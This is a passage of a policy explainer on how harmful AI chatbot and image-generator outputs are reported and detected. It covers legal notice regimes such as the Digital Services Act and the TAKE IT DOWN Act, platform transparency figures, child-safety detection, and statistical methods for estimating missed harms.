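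Even if courts accepted that argument, the notice system would work poorly for private replies. The father's wrong dose is dangerous but probably not illegal. The accusation against the job applicant may be unlawful, but she has never seen the message, so she can't give its location. A notice may also put less pressure on a company that created the content, because the company may have had no legal protection to lose. People harmed by a reply may instead have to sue under ordinary liability law, which is slower and more expensive than submitting a notice.

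The Act requires online intermediaries to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, which could help with complaints that don't qualify as notices. OpenAI lists an AI chat interface as its contact point for EU users and also provides a telephone number. But reaching a person may not be enough, as Allan Brooks found.

### When an output reaches a social network

A generated image posted on a social network is clearly user content, so the network's rules and legal duties apply to it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined what 40 popular platforms said about such material between April and June 2025. The study collected 2,518 web pages and found that 27 platforms explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content.

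| What the platform described | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Applying existing content rules to AI-generated material | 25 |
| Disclosing or labelling it | 18 |
| Helping users recognise or control it | 17 |
| Controlling output from the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limiting how people earn money from it | 6 |
| Restricting it in other AI-specific ways | 5 |

Most platforms had added AI to their existing rules. SoundCloud, for instance, bans impersonation, "including through artificial intelligence". This makes reporting easier, because the user only has to show that a picture is abusive, not that AI made it. The 13 platforms without explicit AI rules can still remove abusive AI-generated pictures under their general rules.

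Labelling rules are harder to use because platforms differ on what needs a label. Only nine defined AI-generated content or related terms. TikTok's definition includes anything that AI has generated or modified, while Pixiv, a site for artists, counts only works made entirely or mostly by AI. A user could therefore be right to report an unlabelled picture on one site but wrong to report it on another.

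The study records what platforms wrote, not how they handled reports, and it predates the American removal deadline. It also covers only the network where the image appears. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires that network to tell the image generator's maker about a valid report.

### The American 48-hour rule

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown, along with any identical copies it knows of. The Act became law in May 2025, and this removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the duty, says the law covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries" made with AI (FTC, 2026).

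The request must come from the person depicted or someone acting for them, and it must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. A person who gets no result can complain to the FTC, according to the National Law Review. The agency also wants people to be able to track their requests, for example with a report number, which is similar to what social media users in Zhang's study asked for.

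The TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly applies to public services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* says that broadband and email providers are exempt. X is clearly covered, but a chatbot that answers one person privately is not primarily a forum. A company whose chatbot sits alongside a public feed may be partly covered. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan note that the test seems to apply to each service rather than the whole company, and that nobody yet knows how broadly the FTC will interpret "service".

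A second part of the definition covers services that publish or make available nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. This lets the FTC pursue some image generators. On 20 May it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" websites, which make clothed people appear naked, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template letter, the FTC (2026) says staff found potential violations, including having no process for requesting removal.

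### The argument over short deadlines

Intimate images can spread within hours, so removing them after a month may achieve very little. Platforms may also neglect reports that carry no legal consequences. Gao and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers posted AI-generated nude images of invented people on X and then reported them. X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within about a day, but none of the 25 reported as nonconsensual nudity within three weeks. The copyright reports probably worked because American copyright law already gave X a reason to act on them. The audit was small and covered one platform, but it is good evidence that legal pressure can matter more than the harm a reporter describes.

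Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that 48 hours is often too short to tell whether a request is justified, and that platforms will therefore remove lawful material to be safe. France's Constitutional Council had a similar concern in 2020, when it struck down a 24-hour deadline for removing certain illegal posts.

The American penalties encourage platforms to err toward removal. A platform can owe up to $53,088 for each violation, and the law firm Reed Smith says one complaint is enough to establish noncompliance if it shows a valid request and an image still online. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no formal appeal.

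Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $100 in lost goodwill and a missed valid request brings the full fine. The platform would save money by granting any request with more than a 0.2% chance of being valid. If only one missed request in 100 led to a fine, that threshold would rise to about 16%. Both figures are illustrative, but they show why a platform might approve many requests that its staff doubt.

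A longer deadline wouldn't necessarily produce better decisions. Reviewers can quickly see whether a picture is intimate, and they often can't establish consent however long they have. For intimate images, 48 hours seems reasonable, and the lack of an appeal is the more serious weakness. An adult performer whose work is removed after a false request needs a way to get it restored. The same deadline would be harder to defend for alleged defamation, where checking the facts can take weeks and the post may matter to public debate.

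Little enforcement evidence supports either side so far. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still encouraging victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. The warning letters don't seem to have led to a public lawsuit or fine under the removal rule yet. The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they grant or refuse, so wrongful removals will be hard to count.

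Enforcement of the European notice rules is also at an early stage. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily hard to report illegal content. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, was for other violations, including misleading "verified" badges.

### Rules written for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply directly to services that generate content for the public, whether or not they count as hosting services. Article 15 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and response time, handle complaints promptly, and reply to the person who complained. It doesn't prescribe what a complaint must contain. When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and spreading the material,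 correct the fault through measures such as retraining the model, and tell the authorities.

These rules would cover the father's chat, and they account for the possibility that the model may need fixing. A draft from April 2023 gave providers three months to stop a model from repeating reported content, but the final version dropped that deadline. The system also serves censorship, since illegal content in China includes some political speech, and complaints about accurate answers can help the state suppress them.

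Since early 2024, Google Play has required Android apps that generate content with AI to include a reporting tool. Users must be able to flag offensive output without leaving the app, and developers are supposed to use the reports to improve their filters. The rule covers chatbots, including private chats, if conversation is a central feature, but it sets no deadline and gives users no right to a decision. Apple's established App Store rule on reporting offensive material refers instead to user-generated content. An app store can enforce its rules quickly by removing an app, but Google's rule doesn't cover people who use the same chatbot on a website.

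California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. The law applies to developers of the largest models and covers extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A chatbot giving one user a wrong dose would not normally qualify. Developers must report their own incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

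The EU AI Act goes further in making the provider responsible for finding problems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to collect and analyse information about how the systems perform after release. They will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for some widespread harms. These duties don't apply yet, and most general chatbots won't count as high-risk.

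Since August 2025, a separate duty has applied to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty applies even if no user complains, so it can cover harm that the user never recognised, and it applies whether or not the developer hosts anything. But it covers only serious incidents, and the developer still has to learn that one has happened. The first sign may be an email to customer support, so the company has a legal reason to make sure support staff pass it on.

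## User reports and automated detection compared, and how they work together

The Digital Services Act also requires companies to publish how often they act on content and what prompted those actions. These figures are hard to interpret as a comparison of user reports and automated detection. A company can learn more by checking how many cases both methods found.

### Who flagged the content that social networks acted on

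Large platforms send a statement of reasons to a public database for each moderation action in the EU, and they publish totals in regular transparency reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight social networks in the second half of 2025. Both sources separate actions that follow a legal notice from own-initiative moderation, the EU term for action a company takes without a prior notice or official order.

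| Platform | Own-initiative actions (company's report) | Actions after a notice (company's report) | Actions after a notice (public database) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 156,329 | 187,022 |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 96,113 | 59,575 |
| YouTube (own-initiative figure excludes ads) | 30.0 million | 418,845 | 210,934 |
| X | 20.9 million | 389,017 | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 3,368 | 1,755,928 |

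Notices led to less than 0.1% of actions on Facebook and TikTok and less than 2% on YouTube and X, according to the companies' own totals. The last two columns should match, but they often don't. Snapchat's report shows nearly 6,000 own-initiative actions for every notice-based one, while in the database its notice-based actions outnumber its own-initiative ones by about 2.5 to 1.

Even accurate totals would not show how much content software detects. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI included ordinary user reports among the ways it learns of content that it then moderates on its own initiative. A case that begins with a user clicking a report button can therefore be counted as own-initiative moderation, while a report made through the legal form is counted as a notice. If social networks count the same way, their own-initiative totals include many cases that users found.

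User reports can lead to a lot of enforcement. Jodel, a small social app, received 675,077 user reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2025 (Jodel, 2026). It took 475,876 actions in that category, excluding those by its automated models, and resolved reports in 31 minutes on average. That is about seven actions for every ten reports, though several people may have reported the same post.

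### What generative AI companies publish

OpenAI's EU figures for 2025 cover ChatGPT and its search feature, customised GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI explains its counting method in a cover letter. One harmful item can appear several times because removing it and closing the user's account count as separate actions. Warnings and suspensions go under the same heading. OpenAI lists each notice under the category the reporter chose but records any resulting action under the category its reviewers chose, so the figures for notices and actions don't match.

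OpenAI's handling times for broad categories can also be misleading, because each is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory had 1,000 notices with a median handling time of 200 hours, and two others had ten notices each, with medians of 1 hour and 2 hours. The category's handling time would be 2 hours, even though nearly all its notices were in the subcategory with the 200-hour median.

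Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* says the output of Bing's AI features mostly falls outside the act's definition of content moderation because users don't provide it. The report describes the classifiers that screen prompts but doesn't say how much they block. It lists 1,817 appeals about Bing's image and video generators between January and June 2026. Anthropic also limits its EU figures to the parts of Claude.ai that it considers within the act's scope, and notes that the official template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

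The clearest figures on user reports come from companion apps. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companies to disclose how many reports worldwide, from users and other sources, they had confirmed as breaches of their rules between July and September 2025. The table combines those counts with staffing figures from eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

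| App | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation | Self-harm | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | Not in its rules | 47 | Not in its rules | 0 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Character.AI confirmed about 58 reports a day and Nomi confirmed four in three months, but this difference doesn't show that Nomi is safer. Character.AI is larger and has more people to confirm reports. Nomi had no dedicated safety staff and did not check the outputs of half its models for new child abuse material. Chub AI could not confirm reports of content that its rules didn't prohibit, and all 47 of its reports were about drawings and came from trusted flaggers. eSafety did not independently check the companies' answers.

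### Child-safety reports

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. That is about 700 a day, and 69% more than the 75,027 it sent in the same months of 2025. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or file, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders or distinct images.

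Waiting for users to report abuse material would fail because the only user who sees the conversation is usually the offender, who won't report it. OpenAI looks for such material with hash matching and classifiers, and its reports cover both uploads of the material and requests for it. OpenAI's total doesn't show how each case was found, but in Anthropic's published breakdown for the same period, hash matching and a classifier account for 97% of its reports.

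There would also be too many files for volunteers to check. Customers of the nonprofit Thorn scanned about 1.1 trillion files in those six months and found 1.4 million suspected of showing abuse, or roughly one in 784,000 (Thorn, 2026).

Reports can increase without an increase in abuse. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it described using only hash matching. It reported 5,005 in the next six months, by which time it had added classifiers. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports. Better detection probably explains part of the rise, but most of the 2026 reports still came from hash matching, so the new classifiers can't explain most of it. Anthropic may also have had more users uploading images, or a larger database to match them against.

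### Why the counts can't rank the methods

Detectors check most outputs before users can report them. If detectors block 900 of 1,000 harmful replies before delivery, users can report at most the remaining 100. When automated detection accounts for a high share of the harmful outputs found, this is therefore partly because it runs first.

The totals also give every case the same weight. A detector that removes a million copies of one spam message will outscore users who report a hundred replies encouraging suicide. Detectors tend to do best on harms that recur in a recognisable form, which inflates their totals. A single report of an unfamiliar harm may be more useful than thousands of repeat detections.

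Incentives affect the figures too. A company may want regulators to see that it finds most problems itself, and some people who send notices earn money from them. According to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026), a company called Enforcity sent 838 unusable, AI-generated copyright notices in six months about material that Automattic's WordPress services did not host. Automattic suspects that such reporters are paid for sending notices, whether or not the notices are valid. Automattic also reports that its social network Tumblr received 120 notices of illegal content from the EU over the same period, about a seventh as many as Enforcity alone sent.

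Published accuracy figures don't settle the matter either. Trujillo's team found that Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 for its automated moderation but a recall of only 0.52. Both figures can be correct when violations are rare. If 1 post in 100,000 breaks the rules, software that misses half of the violations still classifies more than 99.999% of posts correctly, provided it wrongly flags almost nothing. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' videos and comments and 0.9996 for ads. Taken literally, the first figure means its software misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, so YouTube probably measured recall differently from the other platforms.

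The next table compares what each method can do and gives the evidence or reason for each entry. Two of its figures need background. Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, sent platforms 29,640 notifications in 2025 and got 97% of the content removed, according to the EU's Better Internet for Kids portal. Platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million internal appeals over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. The second figure covers decisions by people as well as software, and users who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

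| | Automated detection | User reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything the company scans, but mainly harms it has defined. Thorn's customers scanned 1.1 trillion files in six months. | Only what somebody sees, recognises and wants to report, but the harm can be completely new. |
| Delay | Can block an output before delivery, because no reader has to react. | Always acts after someone has seen the output. Jodel then took 31 minutes on average in one category. |
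| Precision | 86% to 99.8% by platforms' own figures, according to Trujillo and colleagues, but much lower when the harm is rare. | Depends on the reporter. Platforms removed 97% of what one expert group flagged, according to Better Internet for Kids. |
| Cost | Computing for every output, plus staff to review alerts. | Little computing, but staff must read the reports and users do unpaid work. |
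| Privacy | Software scans everyone's conversations, because it can't know in advance which are harmful. | Staff read what a user chose to send, which may include other people's secrets. |
| Resistance to abuse | False complaints can't trigger it, but users can reword prompts to get past it. | Weak if reports cost nothing to send. Automattic got 838 unusable notices from one company. |
| Legitimacy | The company sets the rules and often gives no reason. Platforms reversed 30% of appealed decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert. | Affected people can object themselves, but those who rarely report have less influence. |

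Appeals can help show whether a company has expanded detection too quickly. Anthropic reversed about 3% of appealed bans in each half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, its bans rose from 1.45 million to 11.4 million, and it reversed nearly 11% of those appealed. The additional bans may have been less accurate, but a change in who appealed could also have raised the reversal rate.

### Using the overlap to estimate what both methods miss

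Suppose that in one month detectors find 900 confirmed harmful outputs, users report 200, and 120 appear on both lists. The detectors found 120 of the 200 that users reported, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all harmful outputs, the 900 they caught are 60% of the total:

total = 900 × 200 / 120 = 1,500

The two lists contain 900 + 200 − 120 = 980 different outputs, so neither method found the other 520 of the estimated 1,500. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many of them turn up in a second catch. With an overlap of 120, chance alone gives the estimated total a range of roughly 1,340 to 1,660.

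The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, so users are equally likely to report a harmful output whether or not a detector finds it. Blocking breaks this assumption because users mostly see the outputs that detectors missed. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 harmful outputs. Detectors find 900, block 800 before delivery, and send the other 100 to reviewers after users have received them. Users see 200 harmful outputs, half of which the detectors missed. If users report 10% of each half, they send 20 reports, 10 of which are about outputs the detectors also found. The formula gives 900 × 20 / 10 = 1,800, almost twice the true total. If detectors blocked everything they found, the overlap would be zero and the formula would require dividing by zero.

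The company can correct this by counting only delivered outputs. Detectors found 100 of those and users reported 20, including 10 that detectors also found, so the estimate is 100 × 20 / 10 = 200. Adding the 800 blocked outputs gives the correct total of 1,000.

The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find obvious harms, such as threats, and miss subtle ones, such as plausible medical errors. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful outputs of each kind. Detectors find 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, while users report 10% of the obvious ones and 1% of the subtle ones. Detectors then find 900 outputs, users report 110, and the expected overlap is 81. The formula gives about 1,220, although the true total is 2,000.

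Separate estimates for each kind of harm reduce this error, but they don't help with harms that users never report, such as images the requester wanted. Blocking and shared blind spots can also occur together, so the company can't treat the estimate as either a minimum or a maximum.

Outsiders can't do the calculation from separate totals for detectors and users, because they need the number of cases that appear on both lists. The European Commission might be able to get that number for ChatGPT. The Commission has had powers to investigate the systems behind the service since designating it in August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*.

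### Checking a random sample

Reviewing random outputs avoids the independence assumption. If 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen outputs are harmful, the rate is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, regardless of what detectors and users found. One person reviewing 500 outputs a day would finish in 20 working days.

This takes far more work when harms are rare. In the earlier example, 1 in every 200,000 outputs that detectors left unmarked was harmful. To find 100 of those, reviewers would have to read 20 million outputs, which would take 40,000 days of work. If they read only 30,000 outputs and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 250,000 harmful outputs on a service that produces 2.5 billion a day.

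Sampling more heavily where misses are likely reduces the work. Suppose 10 million of the unmarked outputs scored just below the classifier's threshold, and they contain 10,000 of the 12,500 misses. Reviewers could find about 100 misses by reading 100,000 of these outputs, which takes 200 days of work. The other 2,500 misses are spread over nearly 2.5 billion outputs that the classifier scored low. Finding some of those through user reports probably takes less work than sampling.

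Companies use samples but rarely publish the results. Character.AI told eSafety that it measures precision and recall and does "prevalence testing", which normally means estimating how common a harm is from a sample. OpenAI said that people periodically check its moderation systems' results. Neither sampling nor the overlap estimate can count harms that reviewers don't recognise, such as a sexual picture made without consent.

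Surveys can reach people who neither complained nor appeared in a sample. In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, of whom 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Of those users, 3% said it had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. That would be about 60,000 of the roughly two million Australian children who have used these tools. The four companion apps together confirmed 672 reports about self-harm worldwide in three months. The two figures cover different products and periods, so they don't give a reporting rate, but they suggest that few such experiences are reported.

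### A combined system, step by step

Suppose a chatbot recommends mixing bleach and vinegar to clean a bathroom, which releases poisonous chlorine gas. A classifier trained to look for weapons may ignore the answer because the question is about housework. A good combined system would work like this:

1. Detectors check for known harms before delivery. They block clear cases and send uncertain ones to reviewers. For uploaded images that may show child abuse, OpenAI temporarily removes the file until a person has looked at it.
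2. A user who smells the gas reports the cleaning advice. The report includes the conversation, and software groups it with similar ones.
3. The company looks up the score its classifier gave the answer. A score just below the threshold suggests changing the threshold, while a score near zero means that the classifier doesn't recognise this harm.
4. Reviewers confirm that the advice is dangerous, reproduce it and write a rule that covers other dangerous mixtures.
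5. Staff turn the confirmed cases into tests and training data. They keep some cases only for testing, because a classifier can do well on examples it has already seen and still fail on new ones.
6. The company retrains the classifier, searches the older conversations it still holds for the same advice, and repeats the tests before each new release. A fresh sample then shows whether the fault has become rarer.

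The same process should apply when the new rule wrongly blocks harmless cleaning advice. Users who appeal give the company examples of false positives to train on, alongside the misses that users report. If the company trains only on misses, its classifier will probably become steadily stricter.

Companion apps already do parts of this, though eSafety mostly describes faults found through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Chai and Character.AI retrained their classifiers after such tests, and Character.AI also identified new classifiers and updated its policies. Nomi saved details of some forbidden image prompts for later testing. Chub AI changed nothing in response to its tests during the three months.

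### Where the loop breaks

The process can fail as soon as a report arrives. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, then reported harmful replies through the web form that OpenAI offers under EU law. They got no response to 19 of 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This was a small test from one account, and OpenAI may have read reports that it didn't answer, though a real teenager would have had no way to know that.

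Established platforms also have trouble replying to people who report content. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their notice and how they can challenge the decision.

Review is another weak point. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated reviewers, and even a well-staffed team can't confirm a breach if the rules don't mention the harm. Companies should therefore let reviewers record a case as harmful when no rule matches it, and count these cases. As the cases accumulated, companies would see which rule was missing.

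Even when the feedback loop between reports and detectors works, it can reinforce existing gaps in detection. Confirmed cases come only from what detectors and users found, so a classifier trained on them gets better at detecting harms that somebody already notices. If speakers of some languages rarely report, the new training data will contain few examples in those languages, and the gap in detection may grow. Tests drawn from the same cases won't reveal this, which is another reason to sample conversations or pay testers in each language.

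### Models that people run privately

Both methods depend on a company that can see the outputs or receive reports about them. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a suitable computer can then run a copy. If someone uses such a copy on a home computer to make sexual images of a classmate, no provider scans the images, and the only person who could report them is the person who made them.

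This gap arises when people run open models privately, because they can switch off any classifier that comes with the model. A company that hosts open models can still check their outputs. Chub AI, for example, ran its service entirely on models that outside communities had adapted, and it could have checked every output because users reached those models through its website.

The original developer can still try to make a model safer before publishing it, for instance by removing abuse material from the training data. But eSafety warns that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine them. If someone finds a fault later, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies people already have.

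Detection and reporting become possible again if the person shares the output. A social network can scan the posted image, and the classmate can report it, but by then other people may have seen or saved it.
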